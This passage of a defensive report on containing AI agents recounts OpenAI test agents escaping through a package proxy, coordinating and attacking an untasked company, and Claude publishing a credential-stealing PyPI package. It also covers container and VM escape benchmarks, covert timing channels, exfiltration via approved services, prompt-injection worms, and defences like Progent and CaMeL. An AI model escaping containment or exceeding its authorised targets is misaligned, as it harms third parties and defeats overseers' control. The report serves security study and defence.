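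By November, OpenAI had put several of these measures into practice. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on November 9. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's latest safety overview, describes offline training, an automatic stop if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. When a person has to give that order, deciding whether to give it will cause most of the delay.

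### Anthropic's test package on PyPI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the search found. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth incident from a batch that the search had missed.

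The task was to break into a fictional company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment. Claude uploaded the package to the real PyPI as a way into the fictional company. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

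One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials through the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Like Trivy, the scanner had access to valuable credentials.

Anthropic's first three incidents affected three organisations, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* notes that Anthropic did not give the date of the PyPI case, so the public record does not show how long it went undetected.

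Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, monitor runs as they happen, and confirm that each task has a solution. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before testing begins and report any way out it finds. OpenAI might have discovered the remaining weaknesses in its rebuilt proxy with such a test.

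Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, when "you do not have internet access" would be false. The PyPI case shows why this matters, because Claude recognised early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded from weak evidence that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic reported that newer models took harmful actions substantially less often in a replay of the case, but still at concerning rates.

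### A familiar failure or a new threat?

Horatau, writing as a security engineer, sees the OpenAI incident as an ordinary failure of isolation. OpenAI put agents in separate containers but gave them all access to one shared service with an internet connection. He notes that browser makers assume an attacker will eventually break their sandboxes, and they plan to limit the damage. He argues that OpenAI should have expected the result because it put a model trained to find weaknesses into an environment that had them.

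Much of the record supports him. The shared credential was a well-known kind of mistake, and staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Anthropic's case required even less skill from the model, because the connection was already open. OpenAI's own *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the incident and lists weak access controls among cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades.

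Others think this account leaves out the most important part. Observers quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) consider the incident the first real case of losing control of an AI system, although its immediate consequences were limited. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a misaligned AI went rogue, and that attempts to play the incident down as anything else miss the point. Mowshowitz similarly thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

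Some evidence also supports their view. The agents discovered flaws that the proxy's maker did not know about, worked together across separate tests and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. They were also back online a day after the tests resumed. Repairing known weaknesses in two days wasn't fast enough against many agents searching at once, though it might well have been against a human intruder, who needs time to find another way in.

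OpenAI and Anthropic both first treated their incidents mainly as security or operational failures, and later also blamed their models' behavior. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first understood the case mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). A month later, it blamed both operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

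The two readings are compatible, since poor isolation explains how the agents got out and the models' behaviour explains why they tried. Horatau's reading is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a company can quickly remove a shared service but cannot yet guarantee how a model will behave. However, it understates how much stronger the isolation now has to be. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* argues that authorising a model to attack one target does not limit where it goes. Even a service that only fetches packages therefore has to withstand attacks from the agents that use it, as well as from outsiders.

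Because safeguards were missing, the incident is limited evidence about the products customers use. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, adding the production version of ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, and even a small rate can still produce incidents over thousands of runs. The result is also little reassurance about future tests, because developers will keep switching off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's next model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

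Experts told Alspach in July that the most capable models may need test environments with no outside connection. OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out of them, and it reports escapes from hardened virtual machines. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July incident had already shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. An offline environment also still needs packages, which somebody has to choose, check and copy in.

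## How well sandboxes contain agents

OpenAI's agents left their containers through a package proxy that OpenAI had connected on purpose. Other sandboxes have failed because the barrier had a flaw or somebody misconfigured it. The risk of each failure depends partly on the kind of barrier.

### Three kinds of isolation

Every sandbox relies on a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls each program's access to files, memory and the network. The host is the computer that runs the sandbox. The table lists the main kinds of isolation from weakest to strongest.

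| Kind | How it works | What must fail before a program gets out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | The program runs on the user's own system, and the kernel refuses actions that break set rules. | The rules are too loose, or the kernel has a flaw. | Almost no delay, but commands fail if they need anything outside the rules. |
| Container | The program sees its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel. | The settings expose part of the host, or the container software or the shared kernel has a flaw. | A short start-up, and somebody has to put the right tools and files inside. |
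| Virtual machine | The program runs on a separate kernel, on hardware that the host simulates. | The simulation has a flaw, or the host mishandles data from the virtual machine. | The slowest start-up and the most memory, with less access to programs on the host. |

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. With that default, a harmful command might still read a login key elsewhere on the machine, but it could not send the key anywhere. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can get a command past that process.

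A file altered inside a sandbox can do harm outside it, as with Docker's shared project folder. In July 2026, Pillar Security, which had found the Cursor flaw, published seven write-ups on sandbox escapes. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes the pattern, in which the agent wrote a file inside the sandbox and a trusted program outside later ran it. Programs on the host therefore have to treat files from the sandbox as untrusted, however strong the barrier is.

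Open-source agents and tools on developers' own machines usually run in containers. Large hosting companies more often use small virtual machines or gVisor, a layer that handles a program's requests so that fewer of them reach the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on claude.ai. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on an ordinary container alone. It considers a virtual machine the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

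Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because the typical user can't judge whether a shell command is safe. The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside it. Companies complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

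Start-up time is becoming less of an obstacle to stronger isolation. *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) describes how Replit, an online programming service with hundreds of millions of projects, rebuilt its sandboxes on micro-VMs to isolate them better while still starting them quickly.

### A test of container escapes

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measured how often models could break out of faulty containers. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built 18 tasks, each with a known weakness they had added deliberately. To succeed, the model had to read a secret text stored outside the container. The prompt told it to escape but did not reveal the weakness. Every container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still isolated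 from the real host.

An expert rated the tasks by how hard they would be for a security professional who knew about container escapes, and two others checked the ratings.

| Level | Tasks | Weakness | Estimated time for a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | An obvious configuration mistake | Under 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | A well-known weakness that takes little searching | 10 to 30 minutes |
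| 3 | 7 | One that requires specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 | 2 | A complex flaw that requires research | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 5 | 3 | A kernel or container flaw that requires deep understanding | 1 to 2 hours |

In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5's rates work out to 44 successes in 90 attempts, 14 of them at level 3, so it must have succeeded in all 30 attempts at the two easiest levels. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku succeeded in 18% of its attempts and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

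GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, a much lower rate than the older GPT-5's. Marchand and colleagues suspect that changes in training weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks at first, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before running out of tokens. Its score may therefore partly reflect unwillingness, which a different prompt could change.

The researchers soon had to add a second round because newer models did so much better. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, solved 56% of the tasks at least once, apparently 10 of 18. The success rates below assume that each model again made 90 attempts.

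| Model | Failed attempts | Success rate | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 84% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 67% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 66% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 64% | 15 |

The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit. In the first round, success had risen steadily with the number of tokens, so some of the improvement probably comes from the higher limit. On the other hand, Mythos Preview failed only when the sandbox crashed. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would end the attempt and probably attract attention.

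The study doesn't show how likely a model is to escape from a well-configured, up-to-date container. Every container had a known weakness, the prompt told the model to look for it, and nobody monitored the attempts. The models also had no web search and worked in a simple scaffold, which may have lowered their scores.

While developing the tasks, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped in four ways the researchers had not planned, including through a default password. Developers setting up a container in a hurry presumably overlook more than these specialists did. The researchers conclude that developers should treat a plain Docker container as insufficient by default, and they published the tasks so that others can test their own settings.

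Such tests could also help buyers. Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Willison similarly complains that few vendors document their sandboxes well enough for him to judge how far to trust them.

### Escapes from virtual machines

Marchand and colleagues did not test whether models could also break out of a virtual machine (VM). In August, the security firm Trail of Bits tested this with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the model escaped often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The firm concluded that an "off-the-shelf VM is not enough" for an agent with strong hacking skills (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). It attributes the escapes to the amount of code that an attacker can reach from inside the VM, which grows even with a harmless feature such as a display.

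In OpenAI's own tests, agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and also found new paths to the internet through services for metrics, logging and login, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026). A monitoring service that every sandbox can reach may therefore become a way out, as the package proxy did.

In another of OpenAI's tests, agents in separate micro-VMs with no network connection or shared writable file exchanged made-up secrets through small differences in the speed of the processor they shared. OpenAI had asked them to find such a channel, so the test doesn't show that agents would look for one unprompted. Giving each agent its own hardware should close the channel, but at a much higher cost.

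A virtual machine has its own kernel but still depends on the host's, as a flaw called PwnEscape showed in October. A researcher found the flaw during a security challenge run by Vercel, the cloud company behind the skills.sh registry. Vercel Sandbox runs each customer's code in a separate micro-VM. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), an error in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel let code inside a micro-VM read parts of the host's memory.

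The researcher demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's live service. He also took full control of a host and crashed one, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had demonstrated access to a customer's files or secrets, and there were no known attacks. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and have released a fix.

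A virtual machine is still a better barrier than a container. Models escaped Marchand's easiest containers by exploiting a single configuration mistake, whereas PwnEscape required a previously unknown flaw. However, the PwnEscape researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning, under human direction, so people who run virtual machines should expect more such discoveries and install kernel updates quickly.

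### Fewer prompts, fewer compromises?

Anthropic first reported in 2025 that the sandbox had reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which is the best-known evidence on convenience. The agent can mostly work without interruption because the sandbox already blocks many harmful actions.

The 84% figure measures the reduction in prompts that interrupt the user, not the reduction in successful attacks. Turning off every prompt would reduce interruptions by 100% without protecting the user. Showing that sandboxing prevents compromises would require running the same attacks with and without it and counting how many succeeded.

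Fewer approval prompts could still improve security indirectly. Anthropic's professional testers refused a dangerous command less often as a session went on, so someone who sees only 16 prompts may stay more alert. But few testers refused it even early in a session, so most of the protection has to come from the sandbox.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 provides better evidence on compromises. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so safeguards that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack. This is convincing for that attack, because a sandbox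 can block a connection whatever the user asks for, but the protection depends on which connections the sandbox allows.

### How approved destinations leak

A sandbox without network access can't install packages or call outside services, so many products let users list the destinations a program may contact. On October 12, 2026, AIR, the security company that disclosed Plugin4Shell, reported that data could leave Vercel Sandbox despite such a list.

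*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how a program in a sandbox sent data to an attacker through an approved server. When the program contacted the server, the server had to check a digital certificate, a file used to establish identity. That check led the server to contact an address that the attacker controlled, and the request carried the data. The sandbox itself never communicated with the attacker, and its restrictions on which servers the program could contact didn't limit which addresses those servers contacted next.

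AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out. Its co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so its position is known only through AIR.

Vercel also warns in its documentation that a domain allowlist checks the name a connection gives for its destination, but several websites may share the servers behind that name. By default, the firewall does not check which of these websites receives the request. Many hosting providers reject a request for a different website from the one the connection named, but the customer has to rely on them to do so.

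The approved service may also let the agent send data to someone else. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, which also accept file uploads from any customer. Outside researchers reported a case in which a planted file gave Claude instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account. Every connection went to an approved address, just as postmark-mcp contacted only Postmark. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. It also advises developers to treat each approved domain as permission to use everything that domain offers.

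A program can leak data before it connects to a destination, through the lookup it makes to find the destination's numerical address. Hadad (2026) reports in *Cracks in the Bedrock* that such lookups could carry data out of the sandbox in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. In September, one of OpenAI's models used a misconfigured lookup service to reach an outside chatbot during training, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models until October 1.

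Companies can reduce the damage by keeping credentials out of the sandbox. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that every program inside can read a stored key, and that a thief can use a copy long after the sandbox has stopped. Vercel's firewall can instead add the key to an approved request as it leaves the sandbox. As with Docker's sandbox, a program inside can then use the service but has no key to steal. The firewall can also limit requests to specific pages and actions instead of allowing everything on a domain.

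### Green's case against relying on isolation

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers how harm could spread between agents that each stay in their own sandbox. He starts from the Hugging Face incident, in which agents left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what the other agents did.

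Green then imagines the same setup with email, Slack or shared documents in place of the cache, and people's personal assistants in place of OpenAI's test agents. In a passage Willison quotes, Green concludes that this arrangement has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. Here, an assistant would read a message with planted instructions, follow them and send the message on, using only the access its owner had given it. Green cites research from OpenAI in which models passed on self-copying instructions, but notes that nobody has yet seen such an attack in real use.

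The best defence of sandboxing is that OpenAI's sandboxes were poor. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued in July, before Green's post, that an open-weight model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right scaffold. He thinks the incident surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. Green's account supports Ptacek on this point, since Green reports that OpenAI rebuilt the proxy without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

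Better sandboxes would also make a worm less harmful. Johann Rehberger, who researches prompt injection, advises people to run unattended agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no credentials, and to monitor them. An agent set up this way could still pass on a malicious message, but an attacker could steal little from it. Rehberger gave this advice in August after his own attack got past Claude Code's automated check in about 80% of attempts. In a few runs, the check also stopped Claude from shutting down the malware.

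Green's argument still holds, despite these replies, for any agent that has to communicate. A personal assistant needs access to email and documents to be of much use, and that access lets it receive the planted message and forward it without breaking any barrier. Ptacek's criticism applies to test environments, where a company can remove the connections, as OpenAI did when it moved its frontier training offline. Isolation can provide most of the protection for a task that runs offline and produces a file for somebody to inspect, but much less for an assistant that answers messages.

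According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI similarly relies on sandboxes to contain models during research but, for models in use, adds alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful requests.

### A harmful tool with legitimate access

The bookkeeper's company could put the invoice agent and its email connector in a well-built virtual machine. But a dishonest connector could still send the summary to a stranger through the approved email service, as in the postmark-mcp case.

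The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes the same gap in a case involving gym reservations. The rules limited which service the agent could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox controls whether a program can reach a resource, so another control has to limit what the program may do with it.

A sandbox can still limit the damage a harmful connector can do. The company can keep payroll files and bank logins out of the sandbox, and delete the sandbox after each task so altered code can't keep running. If the connector only needs to read the invoices, the company can share the folder as read-only, which Claude Cowork allows. The connector then can't change or delete the originals, but it could still put false figures in the email.

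These limits apply only if the connector runs inside the sandbox. Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's local connectors out of its virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some had to work with other programs on the computer. A malicious connector would therefore run like any other program the user had installed. Connectors on a supplier's servers also run outside the sandbox, and the supplier receives whatever the agent sends them.

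The company therefore has to decide before each task what to put in the sandbox. If it includes only the current week's invoices, a malicious connector can leak those but not the previous five years of records.

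## Designs that give agents less access

Leaving old invoices out of a sandbox is an example of least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs, and only while it needs it. A sandbox applies this rule to files and networks. Developers can also limit which tools they show the model, which calls and arguments it may use, where data may go, and how long access lasts.

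Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because models often fail to keep to them under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes tests in which four models each faced 500 attacks in two kinds of scaffold. On average, the attacks got the models to misuse their access 91% of the time when the agent chose one step at a time, and 79% when it made a plan first. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use.

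The simplest limit is to hide tools. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent that only has to summarise an email, so it doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete messages. If the scaffold leaves those tools out, text planted in the email can't get the agent to call them. Their design shows the agent a high-risk tool only once the task requires it and a trusted source, such as the user, has authorised it. When they let planted text forge that authorisation, the defence failed. The bookkeeper's agent eventually has to send an email, so the company also needs to limit how the agent uses its email tool.

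### Progent: rules for every call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) places a checking program between the agent and its tools. The program compares every call with a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow the email-sending tool only if the recipient is the finance manager. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message with the reason and can continue with the rest of the task. The check doesn't use a language model, so planted text can't cause it to make an exception.

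Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a model write them:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model turns the user's request into a first list of rules.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the rules may need to change. It does not see the tool's result at this point.
3. If they may, the model reads the result and proposes a new list.
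4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two lists. If the new list allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect at once. Otherwise somebody has to approve it.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the last step with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs more access than the user's request suggested. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests for wider access come from text that a tool returned. The solver cannot distinguish the honest request from the planted one, but it detects that each would widen the agent's permissions and holds each for approval.

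### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Progent can require a particular recipient, but unlike Google DeepMind's CaMeL, it doesn't track where an address came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's design and presents an extension to it.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as one that reads invoices, adds up the totals and emails the result to the finance manager. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the invoices and returns specific values, such as a supplier's name or an amount. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules, for example that an email address must not come from an invoice.

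An instruction planted in an invoice therefore reaches only the model without tools. It might change a total, but it can't add a step to the plan.

A correct plan can still use false data. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated this with a smart lock. The owner asked the agent to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message, but the message had been altered, and the agent admitted somebody else. CaMeL's labels would show that the ID came from an untrusted message, but the owner had told the agent to use that message. A rule strict enough to stop the attack would also have stopped the owner's request, unless it required the owner to confirm the ID.

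Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, the extension rejects any plan that lacks the approval step and sends the planning model feedback on what to fix. For the bookkeeper, the extension could confirm, before the agent opens any invoices, that the plan contains exactly one email. The extension treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

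### AgentBound: limits on the connector

Progent and CaMeL control what the agent asks for but don't limit the connector's own access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the connector with a system modelled on Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs.

In AgentBound, a connector comes with a manifest that lists the general kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing network connections. When the connector starts, the user limits each entry to one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the connector in a container that blocks all other access. This requires no changes to the connector's code.

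Rules that restrict network access offer limited protection because most connectors have a legitimate channel through which data could leave. Bühler and colleagues had a model examine 296 popular connectors, and it judged that 83% needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files.

### SEAgent and PORTICO: labels and expiry

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs can't override. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent adapts this idea to agents. It labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. SEAgent records which tools have passed information to the agent and checks that history before each new tool call.

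One of SEAgent's standard rules blocks sensitive actions after the agent reads unfiltered outside content. If no rule matches a call, SEAgent allows it, whereas Progent would block it. SEAgent's controls are also not fully mandatory, because some rules ask the user, who can choose "Always allow this pattern" and create a permanent exception that takes priority over the other rules. This exception is another form of standing trust, although it covers only one path between tools, not every use of a tool.

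*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that limits how long a coding agent's access lasts. PORTICO starts from a task contract that lists the files the agent may use immediately, the files it may request later, and the events that end each grant. In one example, the agent starts with a single source file and its tests. It then requests a second file, which the contract permits, and receives a temporary handle for it. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options shown to the model.

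PORTICO relies on events it can verify, such as tests it ran itself, so the agent can't extend or end a grant by saying it has finished. PORTICO also rechecks the handle at each use. OpenClaw lacked such a check, and devices stayed connected after their owners had replaced the tokens. Withdrawing access doesn't erase what the model has already read.

### What the tests found

Several of these designs were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return.

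| Design | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the design | Useful work, without and with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench, with ten kinds of agent | 70.3% and 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL | Attacks that falsify data | 49.1% and 23.1% (0% in strict mode) | Much less in a separate rerun with rule checks on |
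| AgentBound | 14 malicious connectors | Stopped 8, partly stopped 1, missed 5 | Not tested |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for useful work | 39.1% and 0% | 73.0% and 68.3% |
| PORTICO | Programming tasks | 10 of 10 and 0 of 10 uses of expired access | 97% with a fixed allowlist, 87% with PORTICO |

Progent's results are better evidence about the model that writes the rules than about the approval step, because Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every request for wider access in these tests to simulate a careless user. The initial rules alone, written from the user's request and never updated, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every request to widen them, no attacks succeeded.

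The main tests of Progent used GPT-4o, an old model that attackers could easily mislead. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because choosing a hotel was part of its job. *AgentCap* (2026), which presents a rival design, included both attacks in its comparison with Progent.

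*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that separating CaMeL's two models reduced successful attacks to 25.0%. The normal label checks added little because a fixable bug dropped a value's label when the second model extracted it. The strict mode, which also tracks outside data that influences a step without appearing in it, stopped every attack.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports another set of tests, in which CaMeL blocked every attack with its rule checks on but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, one model let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category. CaMeL also has trouble with requests such as "follow the instructions in this file", because the planning model has to act on text it isn't supposed to trust.

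AgentBound stopped a connector that switched to an unapproved server and another whose tool description turned malicious after several uses. The attacks it missed either stayed within the connector's permissions or did not involve files or networks. It slowed connectors only slightly, adding at most about 0.4 seconds to startup and under a millisecond to each operation.

SEAgent's 0% is harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues measured useful work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their figures don't show how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks its rules would have blocked. On API-Bank, SEAgent reduced correct results only slightly overall, but on tasks with two tools they fell from 74% to 50%. In a version without SEAgent's memory component, the only two false alarms occurred when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues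 suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which is hard to justify for a site that almost anyone can edit.

The same rule could stop the bookkeeper's work every Friday. Suppliers write the invoices, so the company would reasonably label invoices as unfiltered outside content. If it also labelled email as sensitive, SEAgent would block the summary.

PORTICO's comparison isolates the effect of expiry well, because the other system granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. But the tests deliberately included late attempts to use old access, so they don't show how often an agent would make one. PORTICO also completed fewer programming runs than a fixed allowlist, 161 of 185 compared with 180, although some of the allowlist's runs strayed outside the task. In another comparison, on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, with some contracts ending access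 too early, while a version that never withdrew access succeeded in all 42.

Whether such losses are acceptable depends partly on what counts as useful work. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a boundary that checks each call and removes protected data from the answer before the model reads it. They work for Redpanda, a data company that uses a fuller version of the system. In 3,621 trials on simulated business services, leaks of protected data and forbidden actions fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but completed requests also fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Work completed without a leak or forbidden action rose by about 22 percentage points, so much of the work the boundary prevented had been unsafe. Four answers still contained a protected value that the agent had reconstructed from other information.

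### A policy for the invoice agent

Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the Australian Signals Directorate and the US National Security Agency supports several of these limits, including narrow permissions, protected logs and filtered connections. A small company could turn this advice into the following policy. The last column shows how each rule would have applied to postmark-mcp, the connector that secretly copied emails to its developer.

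| Limit | Rule | Who or what enforces it | Would it have stopped the hidden copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent sees only the invoice reader and the email sender. | The scaffold | No. The agent needed the email sender. |
| Calls | The agent may read this week's invoices and send one email to the finance manager, with no copies or attachments. | A check on every call, as in Progent | No. The agent's call was correct. |
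| Data | Text from an invoice may appear in the summary but may not supply an email address. | Labels, as in CaMeL | No. The address came from the bookkeeper. |
| Connector | The email connector may contact only the email service and may not open files. | A container, as in AgentBound | No. The email service delivered the copy. |
| Time | Access begins with the bookkeeper's request and ends once the email has gone, or after an hour. | Expiring permissions, as in PORTICO | No. The copy left with the permitted email. |
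| Logs | The agent and its connectors may not change the record of what they did. | A separate logging system | No, but an honest record from the email service would have revealed it. |
| Email account | The service accepts a message only if the finance manager is its sole recipient. | The email provider | Yes. The service would have refused the message. |

Under the first six rules, a supplier could not have redirected the summary by planting an address in an invoice, and a cruder connector could not have sent the data to its own server. Postmark-mcp got past them because it acted after the agent's call and through an approved service.

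The designers mostly acknowledge this limit. Bühler and colleagues write that AgentBound can't prevent an attack that obeys the declared policy. Shi and colleagues consider attackers who plant text in a tool's results. Ji and colleagues assume tools come from a trusted supplier, and Millstone and colleagues exclude supply-chain attacks.

A more detailed manifest would not necessarily help either. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches one that records the connector's version, exact permissions, expiry date and publisher's signature. The malicious release would have needed a new manifest, but the developer who wrote the release could have signed the manifest too. His connector needed no new permissions, so only the version number would have looked different.

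The effective rule applies to the message after the connector has handled it. The same approach suits other connectors that can do harm through an approved service. A bank can limit which accounts a payment credential can pay, and a file service can refuse to share documents outside the company. If the service offers no such control, the company has to trust the connector or write its own.

### Who writes the rules?

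Every result above depends on someone choosing suitable rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which independently assesses Progent, warns that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long his contracts take to write. He also used the same contracts to enforce the limits and to score most of the results, so a badly chosen contract would have looked successful as long as PORTICO followed it.

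Models can write a first draft of a connector's manifest. Bühler and colleagues had a model write manifests from connectors' source code and sent 96 of them to the developers for review. Of these developers, 71 never answered, and four reviews were still under discussion. The accuracy of 80.9% that they report is therefore based on 21 decisions, of which 17 were acceptances. One developer objected that the draft allowed the connector to read all environment variables when it needed only a few.

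Stronger evidence comes from a larger check, in which two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 connectors and the model agreed with them on 787 of 816 entries. When it erred, the model usually left out a permission that the connector needed, which would make the connector fail without exposing anything. The researchers spent eight hours each, or about 20 minutes per connector, so a company with a handful of connectors could have someone read the code without spending much time.

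A connector's developer is the easiest person to ask for a manifest but has an interest in requesting more access than necessary. In Millstone and colleagues' design, whoever is responsible for the data sets the maximum access for all agents, and the person who builds an agent can only reduce it. In the bookkeeper's company, the finance department could forbid all agents from sending invoice data outside the company. The bookkeeper could then limit the Friday agent to one recipient, but could not let it send that data outside the company.

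### May a model widen its own permissions?

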